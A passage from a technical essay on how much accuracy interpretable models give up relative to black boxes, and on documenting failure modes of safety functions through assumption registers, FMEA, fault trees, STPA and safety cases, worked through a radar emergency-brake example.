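The loss of accuracy should be largest where many inputs act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that an additive model performs worse on such data unless it includes higher-order terms, which make it harder to read. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. The remaining 10% can still matter. If guessing is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model 5%, a simple model that achieves 90% of this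 improvement is wrong 7.5% of the time, so it makes 50% more errors than the complex model.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Rudin's supporting argument is about how many good models a dataset allows. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the models considered that belong to this set.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains the argument geometrically. Each model is a point, and models that give similar answers lie close together. If the good models fill a large enough region, and simple models lie near every part of it, at least one simple model will be inside. For example, a gently curved line may stay so close to a very wavy one that both predict almost equally well.

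Noise helps to make the region large. As an illustration, suppose a simple model ignores a pattern and therefore predicts the wrong outcome for a share s of cases, while a complex model predicts the right one. If chance reverses a fraction q of all outcomes, the complex model's advantage is

s × (1 − 2q)

With s = 2%, the complex model is 2 percentage points more accurate when there is no noise, 1.2 points when noise flips 20% of outcomes, and 0.4 points when it flips 40%. With a tolerance of half a point, the simple model is in the Rashomon set only in the noisiest case.

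According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), noise in the data makes a model's score vary more from sample to sample, so complex models tend to do badly on data held back from training. Developers then restrict their search to simpler models, a larger fraction of which perform about equally well. This could explain why that fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, is often large in healthcare, lending and criminal justice, where nobody can predict individual outcomes reliably.

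The argument doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular table. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves its result only under certain assumptions, though it suggests that a simple model may exist when many different algorithms perform well on the same data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds large Rashomon sets in most real tables but notes that cases with extremely small ones are easy to construct. The pump that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open is such a case, since any model that ignores a valve is wrong half the time. Machinery often behaves this regularly, so the argument is probably weaker for machines than for patients.

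Two models with equal average accuracy also aren't necessarily interchangeable. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) notes that models in the same Rashomon set, a group of models with similar performance, can make conflicting predictions. Two models that are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases may disagree on as many as 100, and one may make most of its errors on the dangerous cases.

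### Comparisons that found a small gap

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. This conclusion is modest because it would hold even if GAMs matched the black boxes on only some datasets and were less accurate on average.

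In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024) used a public database to predict intensive-care patients' deaths and length of stay. Their generalized additive models (GAMs) had an AUC 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below the best black boxes, even when they used only 2.2% of the available inputs. For deaths, a loss of 0.9 points means that the GAM wrongly ranks the survivor as higher risk in about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. All the patients came from one database, so the gap could differ in other hospitals.

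*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), the broadest review, found that neither was consistently better. It covered 143 papers that tested both on the same data, with 430 datasets in total. The researchers in those papers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the generalised additive model on 19%. They judged the two equal on 9% and reached no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were mainly interested in another model.

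Doohan and colleagues therefore also compared the published errors directly. For numerical predictions, for instance, they calculated

ln(typical error of the GAM / typical error of the network)

which is positive when the network is better. The results scattered around zero. Networks used to have some advantage on large datasets and GAMs on small ones, but neither difference was statistically significant in recent years.

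Most of these networks were tiny. Only about a third of the datasets had enough detail to count the network's parameters, and the median for those was 21, excluding the input layer. Of the networks whose depth the researchers reported, 70% had a single hidden layer. The review is therefore good evidence about GAMs and small networks, but provides little evidence about the large models of 2025 and 2026.

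It also gives a reason to distrust any single comparison. After allowing for dataset size and similar characteristics, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation, depending on the measure, was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. Researchers often use similar datasets within a paper, which may explain part of this. They also prepare data and tune models in their own ways, and most papers didn't describe these choices in enough detail for Doohan and colleagues to check their influence.

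*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is larger in some respects, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, but it compares these methods only with each other. EBMs and symbolic regression did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would do best. A team with a yes-or-no question should therefore try several interpretable models before concluding that interpretability means giving up much accuracy.

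### TabArena and the newest models

Black boxes do better in *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They tested 16 models, most with default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also combined each model's best settings into an ensemble, which averages their predictions.

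The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning on 91% of datasets. The size of each win doesn't affect the rating, so a model that is only slightly better on ten out of 11 datasets also leads by 400 points. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the model's, averaged over all datasets. The table shows both measures and the win rates against the EBM that the ratings imply.

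| Model, tuned and combined unless stated | Elo | Improvability | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% | 83% |
| LightGBM (many small trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 80% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | – |
| FastAI (neural network) | 1250 | 13.7% | 44% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 37% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% | 16% |
| Linear models | below 970 | – | below 14% |

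The EBM beats the FastAI network more than half the time, but on average its error is further from the best, probably because it loses by larger margins than it wins by.

An improvability of 14.4% may correspond to only a small gain in AUC. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is one minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.850, its error is 0.150, and reducing that by 14.4% gives 0.128, or an AUC of 0.872. However, the best method varies by dataset, and a team has to choose one. If it chose RealMLP, the AUC would be about 0.863, which is 1.3 percentage points higher than the EBM's. That is somewhat more than the loss in the intensive-care study. A black box can therefore outperform an EBM on five datasets out of six and still be only slightly more accurate.

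These ratings slightly overstate the accuracy of a readable EBM, because they come from averages of many EBMs. For numerical predictions, an average of additive models is still additive, so a team can merge the curves, but this isn't exactly true for averaged probabilities. With a single choice of settings, the EBM's rating drops to 1236 and its improvability worsens to 15.0%, and even this version averages models trained on different parts of the data.

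Ratings also change as new models join. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces a later copy of the leaderboard, in which the EBM is rated 1272, about 160 points below LightGBM. At that gap, LightGBM would win 72% of the time against the EBM instead of 80%.

Linear models score much lower on accuracy than the explainable boosting machine (EBM), so interpretable models differ too much in accuracy to be judged as one group. A team that tests only logistic regression may blame interpretability for a loss of accuracy caused by the model's assumption of linear effects.

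Most of the newest competitors are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a large neural network once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The network then takes a user's whole training table and a new case as input and predicts the outcome without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) presents one such model for tables of up to 50,000 rows. Prior Labs reports that the model beat tuned tree models on TabArena and won every comparison with XGBoost, a popular tree program, on classification tables of up to 10,000 rows.

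The perfect record is against XGBoost's default settings, which rate only 1229 in the original TabArena results, below the tuned EBM. But Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* also reports that the latest foundation models win about 83% of the time on TabBench V2, a company's benchmark of 189 classification tasks. These results make Rudin's claim harder to defend if it means that a readable model will usually be the most accurate one than if it means that the loss in accuracy is usually small, because win rates don't measure the size of the loss.

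A foundation model can also help a team that doesn't want to deploy one. It needs little tuning, so the team can quickly estimate how much accuracy the data allow and compare that with the accuracy of its readable model. Jia and colleagues went further and used foundation models to choose the pair terms for a GAM.

### What the benchmarks leave out

TabArena covers only tables that suit a random split into training and test data. Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time, data with several records from the same person or machine, and tables with fewer than 500 training records. Many safety functions have data like these. For example, a hospital may train a model on last year's patients and use it on next year's, after changing a treatment or buying a new scanner. Such changes may increase or reduce a black box's slight advantage in accuracy, and TabArena's results can't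 be used to predict which.

A team also can't predict from the properties of its own table which type of model is likely to be more accurate. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) calculated hundreds of properties for the 51 TabArena datasets, such as their size and how much the columns overlap. None of these usefully predicted whether neural networks would beat trees, or foundation models would beat older ones, on a dataset held back from the analysis. Herre and colleagues acknowledge that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern. They didn't compare readable models with black boxes as groups, but there is no obvious reason that comparison would be easier to predict.

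### Images, sound and motion

The results for tables don't apply to images and audio, because a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing on its own. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets made from images because it was unclear whether methods for tables were a reasonable alternative to specialised ones.

The argument from noise also gives little reason to expect a simple model to match the best one here. People looking at a clear photograph of a pedestrian have almost no doubt about what it shows, so if a program misses the pedestrian, a better program could have got the answer right. Many simple models can come close to the best model when even that model is often wrong, but not when it is nearly always right.

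Neural networks were already much more accurate than hand-designed methods when they became the main approach to image recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the winning network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of images, compared with about 26% for the best entry with hand-designed features. ImageNet only tests whether a system can identify what a picture shows, while an emergency braking system must also find and locate every person in the scene. For this task, a fully hand-written method will probably lose too much accuracy to be acceptable.

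With sound and other signals, the accuracy given up depends heavily on who or what turns the signal into meaningful inputs. The 2HELPS2B seizure score, for example, relies on a trained person to read the EEG. If a hospital replaces that person with software, the software's mistakes add to those of the score. A comparison that gives both methods the expert's findings would not measure the effect of the software's mistakes.

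Tracking a camera's position may need much less learning, because geometry exactly relates matched image points to the camera's motion. Learning would add little where most matches are already correct. But if RANSAC has time for only 500 trials and 20% of the matches are correct, a neural network that raised this share to 50% would practically eliminate RANSAC's failures, and the program could still calculate the motion with readable geometry.

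A classical tracker might do as well as a learned one on sharp images and much worse on blurred ones. If 95% of a test drive is in good light, their average accuracy will differ only slightly, so the team should report results for good and poor light separately.

### A procedure for one's own comparison

Published results can tell a team which models to try, but the team has to measure the loss on its own task:

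1. **Give both models the same inputs.** Part of the pneumonia GAM's lead over logistic regression came from more exact inputs. If only one model gets the better inputs, the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the model.
2. **Spend the same effort on tuning.** In TabArena, tuning and combining raised LightGBM from 1206 to 1532. That gain of 326 points is larger than its final lead of 240 over the EBM. A tuned EBM would have beaten an untuned LightGBM, and a careless team could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data.
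3. **Try several levels of complexity.** *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. A GAM is a natural step between a linear model and a black box.
4. **Test on data from a later period or another site.** Keep these data out of training and tuning, and make sure that no patient or machine appears on both sides.
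5. **Fix the largest acceptable loss before looking at the results.** Then calculate an interval for the difference between the models.
6. **Count the rare dangerous cases separately.** Set both models to give the same number of false alarms on the tuning data, because a model can catch more dangers simply by raising the alarm more often.

Suppose a team wants to predict pump failures and tests an EBM and a neural network on the same 2,000 cases from the following year. (These figures are illustrative.) The EBM gets 220 wrong and the network 200, a difference of one percentage point. To find out how certain this is, the team counts the cases on which only one model is wrong. If only the EBM is wrong on b cases and only the network on c, then for n cases in total

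difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 60 and c = 40, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the EBM's true loss of accuracy is roughly between 0 and 2 points. Treating the two error rates as coming from separate tests would give a wider interval, from −0.9 to 2.9 points, because it ignores the 160 cases that both models got wrong.

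If the team had decided to accept a loss of up to 1.5 points, this evidence wouldn't yet justify choosing the EBM. A barely significant difference wouldn't justify it either, because a small test can miss a large loss. With 8,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.5 and 1.5 points, which just meets the limit. The formula assumes independent cases, so if each pump appears many times, the team should instead resample whole pumps at random, recalculate the difference each time, and use the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

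The overall figure may still hide a much larger loss on the most dangerous failures. Suppose 50 of the original 2,000 cases were sudden failures that could injure someone, and that the EBM missed 20 of them and the network missed eight. The EBM's loss on these cases is 24 percentage points. If the EBM alone missed 15 and the network alone missed three, the interval runs from about 9 to 39 points. That is wide, but even its lower end is far above the overall loss of one point. These cases account for 12 of the EBM's 20 extra errors overall.

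Even a model that caught all 50 failures could miss up to about 6% of such failures in use, because the 3/n rule also applies here.

Before giving up on the EBM, the team should look at the 15 failures that only it missed. They may share a combination of conditions, such as high speed with low flow and high temperature, that one more term could capture. The team would then need fresh test data, because it will have used the old cases to improve the model. If the EBM still misses these failures after several attempts, and other readable models do too, the team has good reason to believe the loss of accuracy is real.

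## Writing down what can fail and why

Once a team has chosen a method, it has to record how the method can fail, so that the people who later test, repair or investigate the software don't have to work it out again. Engineers can start looking for failures from the method's assumptions, its parts, a possible accident or its commands. Each starting point turns up failures that the others tend to miss. The example is again the radar brake, with illustrative numbers.

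### The assumption register

Every input and constant in the braking formula stands for an assumption. An assumption register has one entry for each, with the condition that breaks it, the mechanism, the visible sign, the consequence and the response. These are two entries for the brake at 20 m/s, where the formula uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s:

| | Grip | Speed |
|---|---|---|
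| Assumption | The car can slow down at 8 m/s² | The speed reading is at most 3% low |
| What breaks it | A wet road that allows only 5 m/s² | Tyres larger than the program expects |
| Mechanism | The computed stopping distance is too short, so braking starts too late | Each turn of the wheel covers more ground than the program counts, with the same result |
| Visible sign | The command comes on time, but the deceleration levels off at 5 m/s² | Satellite positions show a higher speed |
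| Consequence | Impact at 12.2 m/s | Impact at 9.1 m/s if the reading is 10% low |
| Response | Use 5 m/s² in the formula when the wipers are on | Add 1.6 m to the limit, and warn the driver if the two speeds differ by more than 3% |

Writing down the mechanism helps the team reject responses that won't work. For the wet road, someone may suggest telling drivers to slow down. But the car has v²/16 metres left when the brakes begin to act, and at 5 m/s² it reaches the obstacle with

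impact speed² = v² − 2 × 5 × v²/16 = 0.375 v²

The car hits the obstacle at 61% of its original speed, however fast it was going. A driver who slows from 20 to 10 m/s reduces the impact speed from 12.2 to 6.1 m/s but still hits the obstacle. Changing the constant to 5 m/s² prevents the collision but lengthens the limit from 29 to 44 m, so the car will brake unnecessarily more often.

Some assumptions don't appear in the formula. The brake also depends on the radar reporting the nearest obstacle and on that obstacle not moving towards the car. Engineers can find many of these assumptions by tracing each input to its source.

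Learned models need a register too. For the pneumonia model, one entry would be the assumption that patients receive the same care as before. This stops being true once the hospital uses the model to send asthmatic patients home.

### An FMEA for the brake

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works up to the effect on the whole. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces it to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

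The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A 10 for detection means nobody is likely to notice the problem in time. For simplicity, detection here covers both tests before release and checks while driving, although the car industry now has a supplementary form for the latter.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect at 20 m/s | Detection | Countermeasure | S | O | D |
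|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes too late | Speed reads 10% low | Impact at 9.1 m/s | Comparison with satellite speed | Larger margin and a warning | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Brakes for no reason | Echo from a steel bridge joint | The car behind may run into it | None until the car brakes | Wait for three successive echoes | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Doesn't brake | Program discards echoes from stationary objects | Impact at 20 m/s | None while driving | Add a camera | 10 | 4 | 9 |
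| Brakes too late | Brake message arrives 0.2 s late | Impact at 8 m/s | Time stamps | Give the message priority | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Brakes too weakly | Worn brakes allow only 6 m/s² | Impact at 10 m/s | Sensor in the brake pads | Warn the driver and use 6 m/s² in the formula | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Doesn't brake | Snow covers the radar | Impact at 20 m/s | No echoes at all | Warn the driver and limit the speed | 10 | 5 | 2 |
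| Brakes too late | Radar drifts until it reads 3 m long | Impact at 6.9 m/s | The filter's rejection test misses it | Compare with a second distance sensor | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Chime keeps sounding after the stop | Program doesn't reset a timer | Annoyed driver | Tests cover few complete stops | Reset the timer | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The third row describes a deliberate choice. Bridges, signs and drain covers also reflect radar, and a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable. Engineers may therefore discard echoes from all stationary objects, including broken-down cars.

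A countermeasure for one row can make another worse. At ten readings a second, waiting for three successive echoes takes 0.2 s. If an obstacle comes into view only 29 m ahead, this wait leads to an impact at 8 m/s, just as the late message does. The team therefore has to add the wait to the delay in the formula.

The table contains only failures that somebody thought of. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics in two English hospitals with the hospitals' incident records. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those were missed doses. A team should therefore read incident records from similar products before it considers its table complete.

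### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Teams traditionally multiply the three ratings and address the failures with the highest products first. The late message, which could kill a pedestrian (10 × 2 × 3 = 60), therefore gets the same priority as the chime, which annoys the driver (3 × 4 × 5 = 60).

Shebl and colleagues explain that the ratings are only ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. Only 120 different products are possible, and 24 combinations of ratings give 60. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to 3 × 8 × 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 to 8 × 3 × 8, although both products start at 192. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed".

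The Automotive Industry Action Group, the US car industry's standards body, also suggested in its manual (AIAG, 2008) not using the product as the main measure of risk. Its 2019 handbook, published jointly with the German car industry association (VDA), replaces the product with an Action Priority of high, medium or low (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The team looks up the priority in a table that puts most weight on severity, then on occurrence, and least on detection. For a high priority, the team must either act or document why the existing measures are enough.

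Barsalou gives an example in which this works well. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 for severity, occurrence and detection have a product of 120, as do ratings of 2, 6 and 10, but the first set has a high priority and the second a low one. Barsalou also compared the two methods on 10,000 random sets of ratings. Of the 3,199 sets with a high priority, 249 had a product below 100, so a team with a cut-off of 100 would have ignored them.

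The new method doesn't solve the problem of the late message and the chime, because both have a low priority in the full table, which Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* reproduces. The older practice was stricter, requiring attention to every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product, according to Quality Digest (2020). A team working on a safety function should probably keep that rule alongside the new table. It should also be suspicious of any occurrence rating of 1, which leads to a low priority even for a deadly failure that nobody could detect. Tests can rarely support such a rating, so it needs an argument from the design.

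The lookup table is also sensitive to small disagreements. In the brake's FMEA, the low speed reading (10, 3, 4) gets a low priority and the worn brakes (10, 4, 3) get a high priority, mainly because their occurrence ratings differ by one point. People often disagree by much more. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a British radiotherapy centre whose staff rated 34 failure modes separately. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than five points. When two institutions rated the same radiation treatment in *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, only six failure modes appeared in both institutions' top 20.

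Some of this disagreement may come from the scales. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-point scale on which 5 means that existing checks will very probably detect the cause. Multiplying by that number would move failures that existing checks would probably catch up the list. A team should write a short description beside each rating, including which end of the scale is bad.

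### A fault tree for two channels

An FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it can miss accidents that need two failures at once. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations that could produce it. Suppose the maker adds the camera from the third row of the FMEA, and either the radar or the camera can trigger the brakes. In words, the fault tree is:

- The car doesn't brake for an obstacle if **any** of these happens:
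  - Neither channel reports the obstacle, which requires **both** of these:
    - The radar misses it.
    - The camera misses it.
  - A channel reports the obstacle, but the program doesn't send the brake command.
  - The program sends the command, but the brakes don't respond.

Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10^4. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same obstacle is

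10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that disables both channels, such as heavy snow or a failed power supply. The probability becomes

0.05 × 10^−4 + (0.95 × 10^−4)² ≈ 5 × 10^−6

which is 500 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so improving the radar's separate failures would barely help. A third channel that depends on the same power supply wouldn't help much either. To get down to about 10^−7, the team has to reduce the shared portion from 5% to 0.1%, for example by giving the camera its own power supply and a heated window.

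In the tree for unnecessary braking, either channel can cause the failure alone. If each brakes falsely once in 10^4 hours, the car does so about twice in that time. The camera therefore solves the problem of stationary cars but makes unnecessary braking, the second row of the FMEA, more frequent. The maker could require both channels to agree before braking, but then a missed detection by either channel would be enough to cause a crash.

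### Unsafe commands when nothing has failed

Accidents can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had a rule, simple enough for anyone to read, to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody included them in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

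System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such accidents by examining commands instead of broken parts. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of what controls what and what information each controller gets back. It then considers four ways each command could be unsafe and looks for the reasons each might happen. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Braking, for example, is usually harmless, but not during an aircraft's take-off.

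For the radar brake, the four kinds of unsafe command look like this:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The program doesn't command braking when a stationary car is 29 m ahead |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The program commands braking on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program commands braking 0.2 s after the car reaches the limit |
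| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program releases the brakes after an emergency stop on an uphill road |

The first three are already in the FMEA. The last is new, and it can happen even when the sensors, the formula and the brakes all work as designed. Suppose the brakes are slightly better than the formula assumes, so the car stops a little early. The obstacle is then further away than the limit for a standing car, so the program releases the brakes. If the driver is too startled to press the brake pedal, the car rolls backwards. On a 10% slope, ignoring friction, it hits a car two metres behind at about 2 m/s, or crushes a pedestrian crossing between them.

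The obvious repair is to hold the brakes until the driver presses a pedal. The team must then consider the same four possibilities for the new command. Holding the brakes too long could trap the car on a railway crossing, so the accelerator must be able to release them.

A driver would often prevent the rollback, but Leveson and Thomas insist that a team should list an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists. The safeguard might fail, and nobody would deliberately design a program to release the brakes on a hill.

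A careful team could also have found this hazard with an FMEA by adding "releases too soon" as a failure mode. Researchers disagree about how much STPA adds. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, often involving software. They cite presentations at workshops on STPA and the accident model behind it. Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes, and found that the methods "deliver similar analysis results". Their FMEA included software defects and communication errors, which may have made the results more alike. Theirs was a qualitative study of a single system, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good in general. For a brake with one main command, checking STPA's four kinds of unsafe command adds so little work to an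 FMEA that a team can do both.

### The same rows for a neural network

If the maker replaces the radar program with the camera-based neural network, the team can reuse the failure modes, but it can't fill in all the cells.

| Failure mode | Cause | Size of the effect | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes too late | "Training data" | Only from tests | Late output, reason unknown |
| Brakes for no reason | "Training data" | The car behind may run into it | Wrong output, reason unknown |
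| Doesn't brake for a stationary car | "Training data" | Impact at 20 m/s | Wrong output, reason unknown |
| Message arrives late | Busy data connection | Impact at 8 m/s if the network decides at 29 m | Time stamps |
| Brakes too weakly | Worn brakes | Impact at 10 m/s if the network decides at 29 m | Low deceleration |
| Doesn't brake in snow | Snow covers the camera | Impact at 20 m/s | A blank image |
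| Brakes too late after a knock | Camera has shifted in its mount | Only from tests | The bonnet is in the wrong place in the image |
| Chime keeps sounding | Program doesn't reset a timer | Annoyed driver | Timer value |

The rows about the brakes, the message and the chime hardly change, because those parts are the same in both cars. The cells that matter most for a repair are in the first three rows. "Training data" may well be the true cause, but nobody can learn from it which situations are dangerous or what to change. The corresponding cells for the radar list a low speed reading, a bridge joint and a filter for stationary objects.

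Testing can fill some of these gaps. If testers find that the network misses overturned lorries, the team can write "few overturned lorries in the training images" and collect more such images. But nobody can calculate from this how far a lorry must tilt before the network misses it, or how many similar rows are still missing. An additive model is easier to document because its curves often show the condition directly, as the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve did.

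STPA has the same limitation, but at a later stage, when the team looks for the reasons behind each unsafe command. The table of unsafe commands applies equally to the network, since it depends only on what the car does and when. The team can then extend the control diagram to the people who collect and label the images and ask what they could get wrong, but it can't see which of their mistakes the network has learned.

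*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a learned model in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a clinical process and reports that the model fits in very smoothly. It lists three causes of a wrong prediction: "hardware failure", "unstable model" and "improper input". Hardware failures are rare and easy to notice, so most of the risk must lie in the other two. "Improper input" can become a useful entry if the team specifies which inputs are improper, but "unstable model" mostly restates that the model is unreliable. The occurrence ratings have a firmer basis. They run from fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases to more than one in 20, and a hospital can measure such rates without knowing the causes.

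*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers both FMEA and STPA for finding the social harms of machine learning. Its version of STPA begins with the people affected, their values and what they could lose, and its diagram covers the organisation as well as the model. This approach is better suited to harms that depend on how people use a model, such as a bank rejecting applicants because of a score, than to errors that originate inside the model.

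### Does FMEA suit software at all?

Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, so Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety this way. Examining one component at a time also misses failures that arise between components. Khlaaf sees learned models as harder still to assess, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. She proposes assessing the hazards of the whole system within stated operating conditions instead.

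*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already argued that the existing analyses should apply to both machine learning and ordinary software. It accepts that machine learning has faults of its own, for instance in the training set or the learning algorithm. But all such faults produce an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software take the same form. Sulaman and colleagues add that software FMEA already allows for components that behave incorrectly without breaking down.

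The reply works for the columns on failure modes and effects, because engineers can list "doesn't brake" and its consequences for any kind of software. It works less well for causes. If the only cause listed is "incorrect output for some input", the table doesn't help anyone find that input.

Khlaaf's objection is strongest for the occurrence rating. A mistake such as confusing miles with kilometres is either in the program or not, so giving it a rating of 3, or a probability in a fault tree, means very little. This affects the radar brake as much as the network. But for a functional insufficiency, where the method is inadequate for the situation, the team can rate how often the situation arises. If roads are wet for 15% of the distance customers drive, that number belongs in the table. The team can do this for the radar because it knows which situations to count, but for the network it often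 has only an average error rate from tests.

An FMEA is therefore still useful for software as an organised list of what could go wrong, especially if the team doesn't treat the ratings as measurements. It shouldn't be the only analysis, and Khlaaf's point about interactions is a good reason to add STPA.

### From entries to a safety case

A regulator needs a safety case as well as a list of failures. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the radar brake, the main claim might be that the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle, from speeds up to 20 m/s, on dry or wet roads. The register, the FMEA and the STPA table supply the smaller claims.

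| Entry | Claim | Evidence | What the driver needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reading | The driver gets a warning before the reading is more than 3% low | Drives with several tyre sizes | Fit only approved tyres |
| Wet road | The formula uses 5 m/s² when the wipers are on | Code review and braking tests on wet asphalt | Nothing |
| Ice | The brake isn't meant for icy roads, and the car warns of them | Tests of the warning | The car may not stop on ice |
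| Snow on the radar | The warning lamp lights within two seconds | Tests with a covered radar | If the lamp lights, the brake is off until someone cleans the radar |
| Release on a hill | The program holds the brakes until the driver takes over | Tests on slopes | Press a pedal after an emergency stop |

Dividing the main claim into smaller claims makes gaps easier to find. If the tests on wet asphalt reached only 4 m/s², the claim about wet roads is false, and so is the main claim. The team must change the constant or remove wet roads from the operating conditions.

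A safety case for the neural network has to rely more on statistics. The team might claim that the network misses fewer than one stationary car in 1,000 and support this with about 3,000 representative cases without a miss. This is legitimate evidence, but only for the conditions in which the team collected the cases. The team can calculate what happens with the radar at 17 m/s from the same formula it tested at 20 m/s, but it has to assume that the network performs similarly between tested conditions.

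Both safety cases depend on the operating conditions. The National Academies committee notes that the approach succeeds only if the system works in environments like those its designers considered. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather but may not be safe in a city or a storm. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can assess one for every possible use at once.

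### Limits that users can act on

The last column of the table becomes the statement of limits in the owner's manual. A limit belongs there only if drivers can recognise the condition and do something about it. They can see snow on the bumper, but they can't tell whether a road allows braking at 5 or 8 m/s². Writing that the brake "requires adequate road friction" gives the maker an excuse without telling drivers what to do. The maker should handle such conditions in the design, as in the register's entry on the wipers, or have the function switch off with a warning.

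A manual that lists 40 exclusions may be complete, but few drivers will remember them at 20 m/s. The team should use the display for the few limits that drivers need while driving and keep the rest for workshops and investigators. It can test the wording by asking drivers what they would do in each situation.

For the network, the team can state limits it knows from tests, such as darkness or heavy rain, but it can't warn drivers about an unusual pattern that no tester has tried. The team must therefore add that the brake sometimes misses obstacles for reasons the maker can't predict, and that drivers must keep watching the road. This warning is accurate, but it helps only drivers who stay alert.

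### How these records go wrong

Some teams copy causes from an older table. Such templates preserve lessons from earlier products, and VDA QMC recommends starting from one to save work. Barsalou warns that the team should adapt the ratings to the new product. The causes need adapting too. A template written for radar may list "sensor fault" as the cause of late braking, which is too vague even for radar and, for a camera, leaves out low sun, darkness and dirty glass. A reviewer can test an entry by asking what an investigator would look for in the recorded data. If the entry doesn't suggest anything, the cause is too general.

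Another common defect is that nobody is responsible for an entry. The joint handbook requires the team to assign a person and a deadline to each action, and to confirm afterwards that it worked. Otherwise, "add a camera" can stay in the table for years while everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it. A correction to the handbook (AIAG, 2020) states that if the team takes no action, the risk and the priority stay the same. A planned camera therefore doesn't justify a better rating until it is in the car and has passed its tests.

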